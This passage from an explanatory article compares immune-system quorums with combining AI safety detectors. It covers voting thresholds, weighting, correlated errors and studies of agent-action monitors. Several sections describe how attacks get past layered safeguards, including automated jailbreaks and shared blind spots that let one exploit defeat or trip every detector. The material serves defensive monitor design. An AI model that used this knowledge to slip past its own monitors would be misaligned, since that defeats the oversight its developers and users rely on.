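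Marshall and colleagues found that low quorums are often best when danger is rare or false alarms do a lot of harm. In the first table, a rare danger favours a higher quorum. The results differ because Marshall and colleagues let each individual adjust its own threshold to the situation before the vote. In one of their simulations, 70% of cases are positive and a false positive counts as ten times as bad as a miss. The best threshold for an individual acting alone then gives a true positive rate of about 17% and a false positive rate of about 2.5%. Under majority voting, accuracy falls towards 30% as the group grows, because the group gets only the negative cases right. If only 3.5% of the group must agree, accuracy approaches 100%.

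An AI developer can choose the detectors' thresholds and the quorum together, whereas individual animals may have to set their thresholds before they join a group. Suppose the strict detectors' scores follow bell curves with the same spread in dangerous and harmless cases. Lowering each threshold until the detector fires on 5% of harmless cases would raise its true positive rate from 30% to 56%. A quorum of three out of five would then catch 62% of dangerous cases with a false positive rate of 0.12%. With the strict thresholds, a quorum of two out of five caught 47% with about the same false positive rate. A threshold that suits a detector working alone can therefore be too strict for the same detector in a group.

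Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested quorums on 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists working separately. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without. Wolf and colleagues drew random groups of radiologists, chose each group's quorum using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five could raise the true positive rate to 86.1% with about the same false positive rate as one radiologist, or cut the false positive rate to 22.6% with about the same true positive rate.

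With five independent readers at those average rates, a quorum of three would have achieved both, giving 90.9% and 21.4%. The real gain was smaller, presumably partly because many radiologists misread some of the same mammograms. It also levelled off at about nine readers. Choosing the quorum from the data gave slightly better overall accuracy than using a majority, and giving better radiologists more weight improved it slightly further.

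### Giving better detectors more weight

Giving detectors equal votes can reduce accuracy when some are much better than others. Suppose detector A fires on 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones, while B and C each fire on 60% and 20%. All three are better than chance, but a quorum of two out of three has a true positive rate of 79.2% and a false positive rate of 4.3%, both worse than A alone. Most of the false positives are harmless cases in which B and C both fire and outvote A.

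Each pattern of reports should count according to its likelihood ratio, which is the pattern's probability in a dangerous case divided by its probability in a harmless one. When only A fires, the ratio is 90 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5, which is fairly strong evidence of danger, but the two-of-three rule does not trigger. When B and C fire without A, the rule triggers even though the ratio is about 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9, which is very weak evidence that the case is harmless.

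The best rule fires on the patterns with the highest likelihood ratios. Neyman and Pearson proved that a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate for any fixed false positive rate (cited in Stein, 2017, *Asymptotic Signal Detection Rates with 1-bit Array Measurements*).

Suppose the developer sets a limit on the false positive rate. Each pattern of detector results that fires the trigger adds to that rate by the probability of the pattern in harmless cases, but it also catches the dangerous cases that produce the same pattern. The likelihood ratio measures how much detection the developer gains per unit of false positive rate, so the developer should start with the pattern that has the highest ratio and continue down the list until the false positive rate reaches the limit.

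When detectors err independently, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of the separate reports. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each detector contributes one term. If its true positive rate is t and its false positive rate is f, the terms are:

if the detector fires: ln(t / f)

if it stays silent: ln((1 − t) / (1 − f))

The trigger adds up these terms and fires if the total passes a threshold. Engineers call this the Chair–Varshney rule. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimal for independent yes-or-no reports when the rates are known.

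In the example, A adds 4.50 when it fires and subtracts 2.29 when it is silent. B and C each add only 1.10 when they fire and subtract only 0.69 when they are silent. With a threshold of 3, the trigger fires exactly when A does. With a threshold of 4, the trigger also needs B or C to fire, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.36% and the true positive rate to 75.6%.

The terms also explain why strict detectors need a low quorum. A detector that fires on 30% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones adds 3.40 when it fires but subtracts only 0.35 when it doesn't, because it usually stays silent even when there is danger.

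If all the detectors have the same rates, the total depends only on how many of them fire, and the weighted rule becomes an ordinary quorum. The formula then gives the best k. For the five detectors in the first table, the likelihood ratio is about 182 when exactly three fire and about 13,800 when exactly four fire. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, the probability of danger is 1.8% after three signals and 58% after four. A developer who wants the trigger to fire only when danger is more likely than not should therefore require four. Three may still be the better choice if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

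Many systems use a simpler weight, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the detector's accuracy. It is correct when the two kinds of error are equally likely. Wolf and colleagues used it to weight their radiologists, and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies a version to groups of language models that choose between several answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that when all the models are equally accurate, these weights are equal and a plain majority is optimal. The simpler weight works poorly for rare dangers, because a detector's accuracy then depends almost entirely on its false positive rate.

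Marshall, Brown and Radford (2017), in *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, expect weighting votes to help most in small groups whose members vary widely and are not very accurate. Large groups of accurate voters do well without it. Most AI systems have only a few detectors, which can be as different as a small probe and a large classifier, so weighting should help them more than it would help a large pool of similar T cells.

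The rates are hard to estimate. A detector that gave no false alarms in testing would get an infinite weight, because f would be zero, and it could set off the trigger alone. A developer who has seen only a few dozen real attacks can't estimate t well either. *FIBER* (2026) describes an alternative for 14 detectors of machine-written text. The method fits all 14 weights together to best predict the right labels on a set of training texts, instead of calculating each weight from the detector's error rates. It doesn't allow negative weights, so a detector's signal can never count as evidence against what it reports. It needs many labelled examples, which are scarce for the rarest dangers.

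### Counting votes or adding scores

If a detector's score is reduced to whether it crosses a threshold, a near miss counts the same as no sign of danger, and a score just over the threshold counts the same as an extreme one.

To see how much this loses, suppose again that scores follow bell curves. Each detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 in harmless cases and 2.49 in dangerous ones. A threshold of 1.64 gives the familiar rates of 80% and 5%. With x as the score, the log-likelihood ratio is:

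ln(likelihood ratio) = 2.49x − 3.09

A score just under the threshold is about 2.7 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one. But if the detector reports only yes or no, the trigger has to treat that score like any other no, and a no is almost five times as likely in a harmless case. If all five detectors score just under the threshold, a vote counts zero yeses, even though the five scores together are about 150 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one.

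Adding the five scores is the best possible rule here because each log-likelihood ratio is a straight line in x. At the same false positive rate as a quorum of three, 0.12%, the sum catches 99.4% of dangerous cases instead of 94.2%. A developer who counted votes would need nine of these detectors, with a quorum of four, to do as well as the sum of five.

Research on sensor networks gives similar comparisons. *Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals* (2019) considers sensors that each send a single bit to a central computer. If each sensor reduces its raw measurement to one bit, the network needs about 3.3 times as many sensors to match a network that sends full measurements. If each sensor first converts its measurement to a likelihood ratio and then reduces that to one bit, the network needs only about 1.53 times as many. The signal pushes measurements away from zero in both directions,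 and the likelihood ratio is high for both.

Sensor networks accept this loss because one-bit reports save bandwidth and battery power, as Abdelkader and colleagues explain. AI detectors that run in the same data centre have little need to save either, so the usual engineering reason for voting mostly doesn't apply to them. Anthropic's system already avoids the loss by adding a probe's score to a classifier's.

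A score of 0.9 from one detector may be much stronger evidence than 0.9 from another, so adding the scores directly would give the detectors the wrong weights. The developer first has to convert each score to a log-likelihood ratio, using examples of both dangerous and harmless cases. A vote requires only an estimate of how often each detector is wrong at one threshold.

Voting also limits the damage one broken detector can do. In the bell-curve example, the trigger fires when the five scores add up to more than about 6.8. A faulty detector stuck at 8 could set it off even when the other four gave ordinary harmless scores. Under a quorum of three, the same fault would add only one vote.

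A compromise is to let each detector report one of a few levels, such as low, medium, high and very high. The top level limits how much any one detector can add. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) found that the number of sensors needed for the same performance falls gradually as each report carries more bits, so even a few levels recover some of the information lost in a yes-or-no report.

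## What happens when detectors make the same mistakes?

The calculations so far assume that detectors err independently. When detectors make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence. For rare dangers, even a few shared errors can undo most of the benefit of a quorum.

### The chance that two detectors err together

Error correlation is how much two detectors tend to err on the same cases, from 0 if their errors are independent to 1 if they are identical. A developer has to measure it separately for harmless cases, where an error is a false alarm, and for dangerous cases, where an error is a miss. Two text classifiers might both fire on a novelist's questions about poisons but miss different attacks. A single correlation over all cases would hide this difference, because when only 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, nearly all errors are false alarms.

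To find the chance of a joint error, let E₁ be 1 if the first detector errs on a case and 0 if it does not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second detector. Their error rates are p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both detectors err, so its average is the chance of a joint error. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance of the two errors, and dividing the covariance by their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

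P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to split joint errors into two parts. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce anyway, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two of the detectors in the running example, each with a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, it gives:

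| Error correlation | Both fire on a harmless case | Both miss a dangerous case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.2 multiplies joint false alarms by almost five but less than doubles joint misses. For two detectors with the same error rate p, a correlation of ρ multiplies joint errors by 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, which grows as p shrinks. Two detectors that each have a false positive rate of 0.1% would fire together on harmless cases about 200 times as often at a correlation of 0.2 as they would if they were independent. So detectors with the lowest individual error rates can fall furthest short of what a developer expects from combining them.

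Whether shared errors do harm also depends on the quorum. If both detectors must fire, shared false alarms do harm, but shared misses help a little. At a correlation of 0.2, both detectors catch 67% of dangerous cases, compared with 64% if their misses were independent. If either detector is enough, the reverse is true.

The 0-to-1 correlation scale can mislead when detectors have different error rates, because two detectors cannot err together more often than the more accurate one errs. If one has a false positive rate of 5% and the other 20%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.46, even when the second fires on every harmless case that sets off the first. A correlation of 0.4 between them is therefore close to the worst possible.

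### One common cause and five detectors

The two-detector formula is not enough to calculate how often a quorum of three out of five errs, because it doesn't give the rate at which three or more detectors err together. Calculating that rate requires a model of why they err together.

A simple one supposes that in a share r of cases, all five detectors copy a single verdict, and that in the remaining cases they err independently. (Here r is the share of copied cases, not the base rate.) An authorised test of a company's login page, for example, might contain the same text as a real attack, and every detector might react to that text. The copied verdict is right and wrong as often as any one detector's, so each detector still has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Any two detectors then have an error correlation of exactly r. For either rate:

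trigger's rate = r × (one detector's rate) + (1 − r) × (rate with independent detectors)

With r at 0.2 and a quorum of three, the false positive rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, compared with 0.12% for independent detectors. The last column below again assumes that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous.

| Quorum | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
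| One of five | 96.0% | 19.1% | 0.05% |
| Two of five | 95.5% | 2.8% | 0.34% |
| Three of five | 91.4% | 1.1% | 0.83% |
| Four of five | 75.0% | 1.0% | 0.74% |
| Five of five | 42.2% | 1.0% | 0.42% |

A quorum of three is still much better than a single detector, but raising the quorum further now achieves almost nothing. Among a million cases, a quorum of three catches 91 of the 100 dangerous ones and gives about 10,900 false alarms. Requiring all five detectors to agree removes only about 900 of those false alarms and loses more than half of the real detections. With independent detectors, 99% of the alarms from a quorum of five were real. When detectors make the same mistakes, under half of one percent are real, a lower share than for a quorum of three.

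When all the detectors copy the same false alarm, they meet any quorum, so no choice of k can push the false positive rate below r times the individual rate, or 1% in this example. Adding detectors that copy the same verdict doesn't lower this limit. Similarly, all the detectors copy a miss in 4% of dangerous cases, so even a quorum of one can catch at most 96%.

For rare dangers, r must be very small. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, even a trigger that caught every dangerous case would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be real. If each detector has a false positive rate of 5%, reaching that level requires an r of no more than 0.2%, or one case in 500. Increasing r raises the false positive rate of strict quorums by the largest factor. When r goes from 0 to 1%, the rate for four out of five rises from 0.003% to 0.053%, almost eighteen times as high.

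Engineers long ago met this problem, which they call common-cause failure, in machines with backup parts. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The simplest model uses a beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual for reliability software, explains that the model assumes the shared cause makes every part in the group fail at once. In the detector example, the beta factor is r, the fifth of each detector's errors that come from copied verdicts.

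ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives an example with two disks that hold the same data. Each disk fails an average of 0.017 times a year, and 8% of those failures (the beta factor) are due to overheating that destroys both disks. If nobody replaced a failed disk before the end of the year, separate failures would destroy both disks in about 0.024% of years, and overheating would do so in about 0.14%. Overheating would therefore cause most losses of both disks, even though it causes only 8% of each disk's failures.

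The fixed limit on false alarms comes from assuming that detectors copy each other completely or not at all. Detectors could also make the same errors because some cases are harder than others. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty alone can make independently developed programs fail together.

Suppose that each harmless case has its own probability of setting off a detector, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 5% and the same correlation of 0.2 between any two detectors. A quorum of three then has a false positive rate of 2.0%, a quorum of four 0.58% and a quorum of five 0.11%. A quorum of three does worse than under the common-cause model and a quorum of five does much better, although it still gives over 3,000 times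 as many false positives as five independent detectors would. A developer who knows only the correlation between pairs can't tell which of the two models applies, and has to count how often three, four or five detectors fire together.

### How many independent detectors are correlated ones worth?

The effective number of detectors is a way to summarise correlation in a single figure. If n independent detectors each err with probability p, the share of them that err varies from case to case with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A smaller group of independent detectors would show the same variance, and its size is:

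effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five detectors with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of 2.8, meaning they are equivalent to 2.8 independent detectors. As the number of detectors grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.2 even a thousand detectors would be equivalent to no more than five independent ones.

This is a good guide for a moderate quorum but a bad one for a strict quorum. Three independent detectors with a quorum of two would have a true positive rate of 89.6% and a false positive rate of 0.7%, close to the 91.4% and 1.1% for three out of five in the common-cause model. If all three had to agree, their false positive rate would be 0.0125%, but five correlated detectors that must all agree have a rate of 1%, eighty times as high. The formula describes the ordinary spread of errors, while the false positive rate of a strict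 quorum depends on the rare cases in which all the detectors are wrong at once.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number for a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task called natural language inference. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their majority.

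Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five models were already equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would produce less than one such case on average. All nine were right on 290 pairs, compared with about 29 expected from their individual error rates if errors were independent. On 29 of the 51 pairs, the models all chose the same wrong answer, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers. A yes-or-no detector can be wrong about a given case in only one way, so both kinds of shared error would count towards a quorum.

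The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Rewording the question, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers hardly changed the effective number of independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94.

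Panels of people did better, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the comparison favours people because of how the right answers were defined. Kohli simulated panels of ten by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people had given each item, and the majority of those same hundred labels defined the right answer, so any mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

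Language inference is also very different from detecting danger. The models were wrong about a third of the time, people disagreed about many of the sentences, and no answer was rare in the way that attacks are. The correlation also depended on the correct answer. On pairs that were contradictions, the correlation was 0.48 and the effective number fell to 1.85. On neutral pairs, the effective number was 2.40. Danger detectors may likewise have one correlation for harmless cases and another for dangerous ones, and either could differ from 0.39. Kohli also tried a less ambiguous task, in which the models chose the better of two answers. They were much more accurate, and the majority was right 92.7% of the time, but the effective number was still only about 2.0.

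### Why accurate models share errors

In Kohli's panel, mistakes were correlated even between models from different companies, which train on different data. The correlation averaged 0.39 for models from different families, only slightly below the figure of about 0.44 for two models from the same family. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One Google model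 and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public record of a connection between the two.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised the rate of agreement by about 5.5 percentage points, while coming from the same company raised it by 2.2 points.

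Capable models may make the same mistakes because they represent text internally in similar ways, and Kim and colleagues cite research that has found such similarities. Another possible explanation is that accurate models err mostly on very hard or badly written questions, which other accurate models also get wrong. A mistake in the answer key would also produce apparent shared errors, because two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for a trigger because an attacker could exploit a blind spot that several models share, but not a mistake in an answer key.

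A developer also can't use the 60% figure as the error correlation in the formula for joint errors, because it describes which wrong answer two models chose once both had erred, not how often they erred on the same question. In a small example from medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured joint errors directly for groups of three models that answered 200 radiology questions. All three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions, and a majority vote was less accurate than the best model in the group.

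### Do probes share errors too?

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, the errors of activation probes, which read a model's internal numbers instead of its text, could be more independent than the errors in the models' answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 openly available models from five families judge claims from five datasets. They compared pairs of models by their yes-or-no answers and by linear probes on their activations, and counted a false agreement whenever both members of a pair accepted a false claim.

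After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the study found false agreements on 13.3% of false claims with the models' answers and 9.1% with probes. Almost all of this improvement came from better accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% of false claims to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. A second type of probe had clearly more correlated errors than the answers did.

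Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and false agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the errors that two models share instead of assuming that models from different families make independent errors.

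These results apply to two probes on two different models. Many AI companies pair a probe on the main model with a separate text classifier, a combination the study did not test.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify false agreements after the fact. They trained a classifier on both models' activations to rank the claims both had accepted by how likely they were to be false. On data like its training data, the classifier ranked a random false claim above a random true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of simple factual statements, reviewing the top-ranked tenth of the accepted claims found 78% of the false agreements.

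The method worked much worse on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained everything on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, the 82% fell to about 64%, and in some cases the ranking was worse than guessing. Reading two models together gave no advantage over reading the better one alone. An ordinary probe trained to tell true claims from false ones ranked the same claims better, at 90%. So the activations contain signs of shared errors, but these seem to be signs that one model is wrong, which a better single detector would also pick up.

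Another method in the same study needs no labelled answers. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. They both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The true rate of false agreement is 10%, but the contradictions show only that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs the models are consistently wrong, which the method can't distinguish from being right. The more consistent a detector's answers are, the fewer of its errors this method can reveal. The method would also be hard to apply to most safety detectors, because a user's request rarely has an exact opposite.

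### Measurements on safety detectors

Yang measured correlation among detectors that decide whether to block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. The study used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Four of the detectors were language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules for finding dangerous patterns in the text of an action.

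Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both did so in 5.2%, or 29 of the 560. The formula for joint errors gives a correlation of 0.43. The median for all six pairs of language models was also 0.43 when Yang counted referring an action to a person as a miss. The formula for the effective number makes two detectors with that correlation equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A fifth language model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shared misses with the other four to about the same extent.

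The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the language models, almost exactly what would be expected if their misses were independent. Across the four pairs of the rules with a language model, the median correlation was about 0.01.

There were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation between the rules and the language models, so Yang does not conclude that they are independent. The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and patched them using the other. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. In a further test on risky pieces of code from another research team, all the detectors missed most of them, and the errors of the rules and the language models were about halfway between independent and fully shared.

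Improving one detector didn't necessarily reduce shared misses. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (again counting referrals as misses). But at least three of the four language models already caught each dangerous action that the new rules caught, so any combination of the rules with three of the models missed the same actions as before.

Nobody in Yang's study tried to evade the detectors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open model, one at a time, by running an automated attack against each with 100 harmful requests. Requests that got through one safeguard tended to get through the others, with an average correlation of 0.59 between pairs, excluding one classifier that blocked nearly everything. This doesn't establish that the safeguards shared weaknesses, because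 two runs of the attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard.

After Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for the difficulty of each request, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. On a second model that refused harmful requests more readily, allowing for difficulty removed only about a third of the correlation. Yang estimated that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of shared misses, depending on the measure. Kohli attributed only 7% of the panel's lost accuracy to difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

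These percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap probably comes mainly from how each study defined difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among people, while the other two used the failures of AI systems. If a case is easy for people but hard for every model, Kohli's method would attribute the models' shared failure to something other than difficulty. A quorum fails whether the case is hard or the detectors share a flaw, because either one misleads several detectors at once.

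The study by Alotaibi and Ahmed also provides some of the little evidence on false alarms. In their system any one of seven safeguards could cause a refusal, so the quorum was one. If the safeguards had erred independently, at least one of them would have refused 81% of the 100 harmless requests. When each safeguard was tested alone, only 60% of the requests were refused by at least one, so their false alarms overlapped. Part of the overlap came from the model they were protecting, which refused 8% of the requests without any safeguard. If every safeguard shared those refusals but otherwise erred independently, the expected figure would be about 68%, much closer to the actual 60%.

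With all seven safeguards running together, however, the system refused 83%. Two of them alter what the model reads, which led to refusals that no safeguard had caused alone. Testing the safeguards separately also made the system look safer than it was. The separate results for the six weaker safeguards implied that attacks would get past all of them for 47% of the harmful requests, but an attack aimed at the six together succeeded for 57%.

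The evidence on safety detectors is therefore mostly about misses, while a strict quorum depends on joint false alarms, which are much rarer. Yang's collection included 379 harmless actions. Two detectors with false positive rates of 5% would both fire on about one of them if the detectors were independent, and on four or five if their correlation were 0.2, a difference that could easily be chance. To show with 95% confidence that five detectors all fire on no more than 0.01% of harmless cases, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no such alarm. Companies with a lot of ordinary traffic could collect that many fairly easily, because people would have to check only the few cases on which all five detectors fired. Joint misses are harder to measure, since real attacks are scarce and the ones that every detector misses leave no alarm to check.

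## How far does the comparison with the immune system hold?

Many T cells can also make the same error at once, and a quorum does not always protect the body when they do. Some autoimmune diseases may start when an infection makes many T cells react to the body's own peptides, and certain bacterial toxins activate a large share of all T cells at the same time.

### How an infection could push self-reactive cells past the quorum

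Yin and colleagues used a computer simulation to study how an infection might help T cells that react to the body's own tissue reach a quorum. In the simulation, T cells react strongly to a viral peptide. Some of these cells also bind a self peptide in the same tissue, but too weakly for it to activate them by itself. Once the viral peptide has activated them, they need less stimulation to react again, so the self peptide is enough. Together with any cells that already react to the tissue's self peptides, they can reach the quorum.

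The team estimated the drop in the activation threshold from an experiment. They gave T cells increasing concentrations of a peptide and measured how many responded. If c is the concentration at which half the cells respond, then:

c for new cells / c for previously activated cells = e^ΔE

Here ΔE is the difference between the binding strengths that the two kinds of cell need, in units of thermal energy. It was about 3, so previously activated cells responded to roughly a twentieth of the concentration that the other kind needed.

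The simulation started with a million immature T cells and 10,000 self peptides. Each cell met 8,000 of the peptides in a simulated thymus, and 40,000 cells survived. Yin and colleagues then chose ten self peptides for an infected tissue and added foreign peptides from the bacterium *Listeria* one at a time. If a foreign peptide activated at least ten cells, the simulation tested those cells against the ten self peptides at the lower threshold. An autoimmune response began if the cells reacting to self peptides, old and new, reached a quorum of ten.

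The risk rose steadily as the number of foreign peptides went from zero to ten. T cells usually target only a few peptides in a short infection but many more in a long or severe one, so this rise could explain why autoimmune disease sometimes follows a persistent infection after a delay. The increase was modest, though. For two variants of the model, the graphs run only from 1 to 1.2 times the risk without an infection.

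A quorum of ten gave a lower risk than a quorum of one, both before and during an infection. A larger quorum also made the immune system less sensitive to a poor thymus. When T cells met only 6,500 self peptides there, the risk during an infection rose less if the quorum was larger. A quorum of about ten gave most of this benefit.

The simulated quorum still failed far more often than it would have if T cells reacted independently. Yin and colleagues estimated that a foreign peptide activates five T cells on average and a self peptide one. With independent reactions, about 2% of foreign peptides and 1 in 10 million self peptides would then reach the quorum. The simulation gave these results instead:

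| Peptides tested | Activated no T cells | Activated 1 to 9 | Activated 10 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 self | 9,987 | 5 | 8 |
| 40,000 foreign | 39,901 | 43 | 56 |

Most of the self peptides that activated any T cells activated enough to reach the quorum. Self peptides reached it about 8,000 times as often as estimated for independent cells, while foreign peptides reached it less than a tenth as often as estimated. Raising the quorum from one cell to ten didn't increase the difference between self and foreign. Foreign peptides caused a response 1.9 times as often as self peptides with a quorum of one, and 1.75 times as often with a quorum of ten. These ratios are rough because so few self peptides activated any T cells.

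A "sticky" peptide, made of strongly water-repelling amino acids, binds many different receptors, so the cells that react to it do not react independently. It resembles a harmless request that looks dangerous to every detector, such as an authorised test of a login page. The Poisson calculations for a quorum of 40 cells assume independence, so they probably overstate how selective the quorum is.

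Yin and colleagues think their model exaggerates the problem. Taken literally, it implies that everyone would eventually develop an autoimmune disease, because everyone has some sticky self peptides. They point out that it overstates how strongly water-repelling amino acids bind and uses the same quorum for every peptide. In the body, regulatory T cells probably raise the quorum for sticky self peptides, as Mora and Walczak also propose.

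### What infections do in real patients

The best evidence that a persistent infection can lead to an autoimmune disease comes from multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerves. Barnes (2022), in *Infection with Epstein Barr virus increases risk of multiple sclerosis*, summarises a study of more than 10 million US military personnel over 20 years. Of 801 people who developed the disease, all but one had been infected with Epstein–Barr virus, and infection raised the risk 32-fold. The median delay between infection and disease was 7.5 years, according to *A role for the Epstein–Barr virus in multiple sclerosis aetiology?*. Horwitz, Hayes-Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Falling down the biological rabbit hole*, object that the strong association held only for people infected recently and during their service.

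Yin and colleagues also cite a study of 570,133 children with enterovirus infections. Their risk of type 1 diabetes rose faster over ten years than that of similar children without an infection.

Neither study measured how many T cells were reacting, so they support a link between infection and disease but not the idea of a quorum. Other research has found T cells in multiple sclerosis patients that react both to Epstein–Barr virus and to proteins in the nerves' insulation, but such cells could cause disease without a quorum.

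The military study found no increase in multiple sclerosis among people who carried cytomegalovirus, another persistent virus, which makes it harder to explain the risk by the number of viral peptides alone. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that only certain viruses have peptides similar enough to the right self peptides.

One proposed test of the model is to immunise mice with increasing numbers of tuberculosis peptides that resemble mouse peptides. More peptides should cause more autoimmunity. But in the model's own simulation the risk also rises with a quorum of one, so this result alone would not show that a quorum is involved. An experiment would also have to vary the quorum, for example by changing the number of regulatory T cells.

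### Toxins that activate T cells whatever they recognise

Some strains of *Staphylococcus* and *Streptococcus* release proteins called superantigens. Normally, a T cell activates only if its receptor fits the peptide that another cell displays. A superantigen attaches to the outside of both the receptor and the displaying protein and holds them together, which activates the T cell whatever the peptide is. *Toxic Shock Syndrome* (Atchade, De Tymowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that superantigens activate 5–30% of all T cells. Other estimates are lower, such as the 1–10% that *T-cell activation or tolerization* gives for a single superantigen. An ordinary antigen activates less than 0.01%, according to *Superantigens in Cancer Immunotherapy*.

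The activated cells release so much inflammatory signalling protein that blood vessels leak, blood pressure falls and organs can fail. This is toxic shock syndrome, which is rare but can be fatal.

A quorum high enough to prevent this response would also prevent the response to most infections. Even 1% of the 40,000 T cells in Yin and colleagues' simulation is 400 cells, which is 40 times the quorum, so the quorum would have to be raised above 400.

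A superantigen activates only T cells whose receptors carry particular versions of one segment, to which it attaches, but T cells with very different peptide-binding sites can share that segment. Similarly, several AI detectors might look for different dangers but all be built on the same language model. An input that exploits a flaw in that model could set off all of them, and an attacker could use it to shut a system down. The same weakness can also make detectors miss dangers. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research showing that an attacker who targets a property shared by several classifiers can defeat the whole group with the same effort as defeating one.

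Antibodies that neutralise superantigens, not the quorum, seem to protect the body from them. In a study of 262 American women, 4.2% persistently carried *Staphylococcus* that makes the main toxin behind menstrual toxic shock. Most women who develop the syndrome have no detectable antibodies against that toxin. Changing the conditions that favour the toxin also helps. Cases in the United States peaked at 13.7 per 100,000 people in the 1980s, when highly absorbent tampons were in use, and fell after manufacturers changed them. In recent studies, the yearly rate of staphylococcal toxic shock is 0.03 to 0.07 per 100,000.

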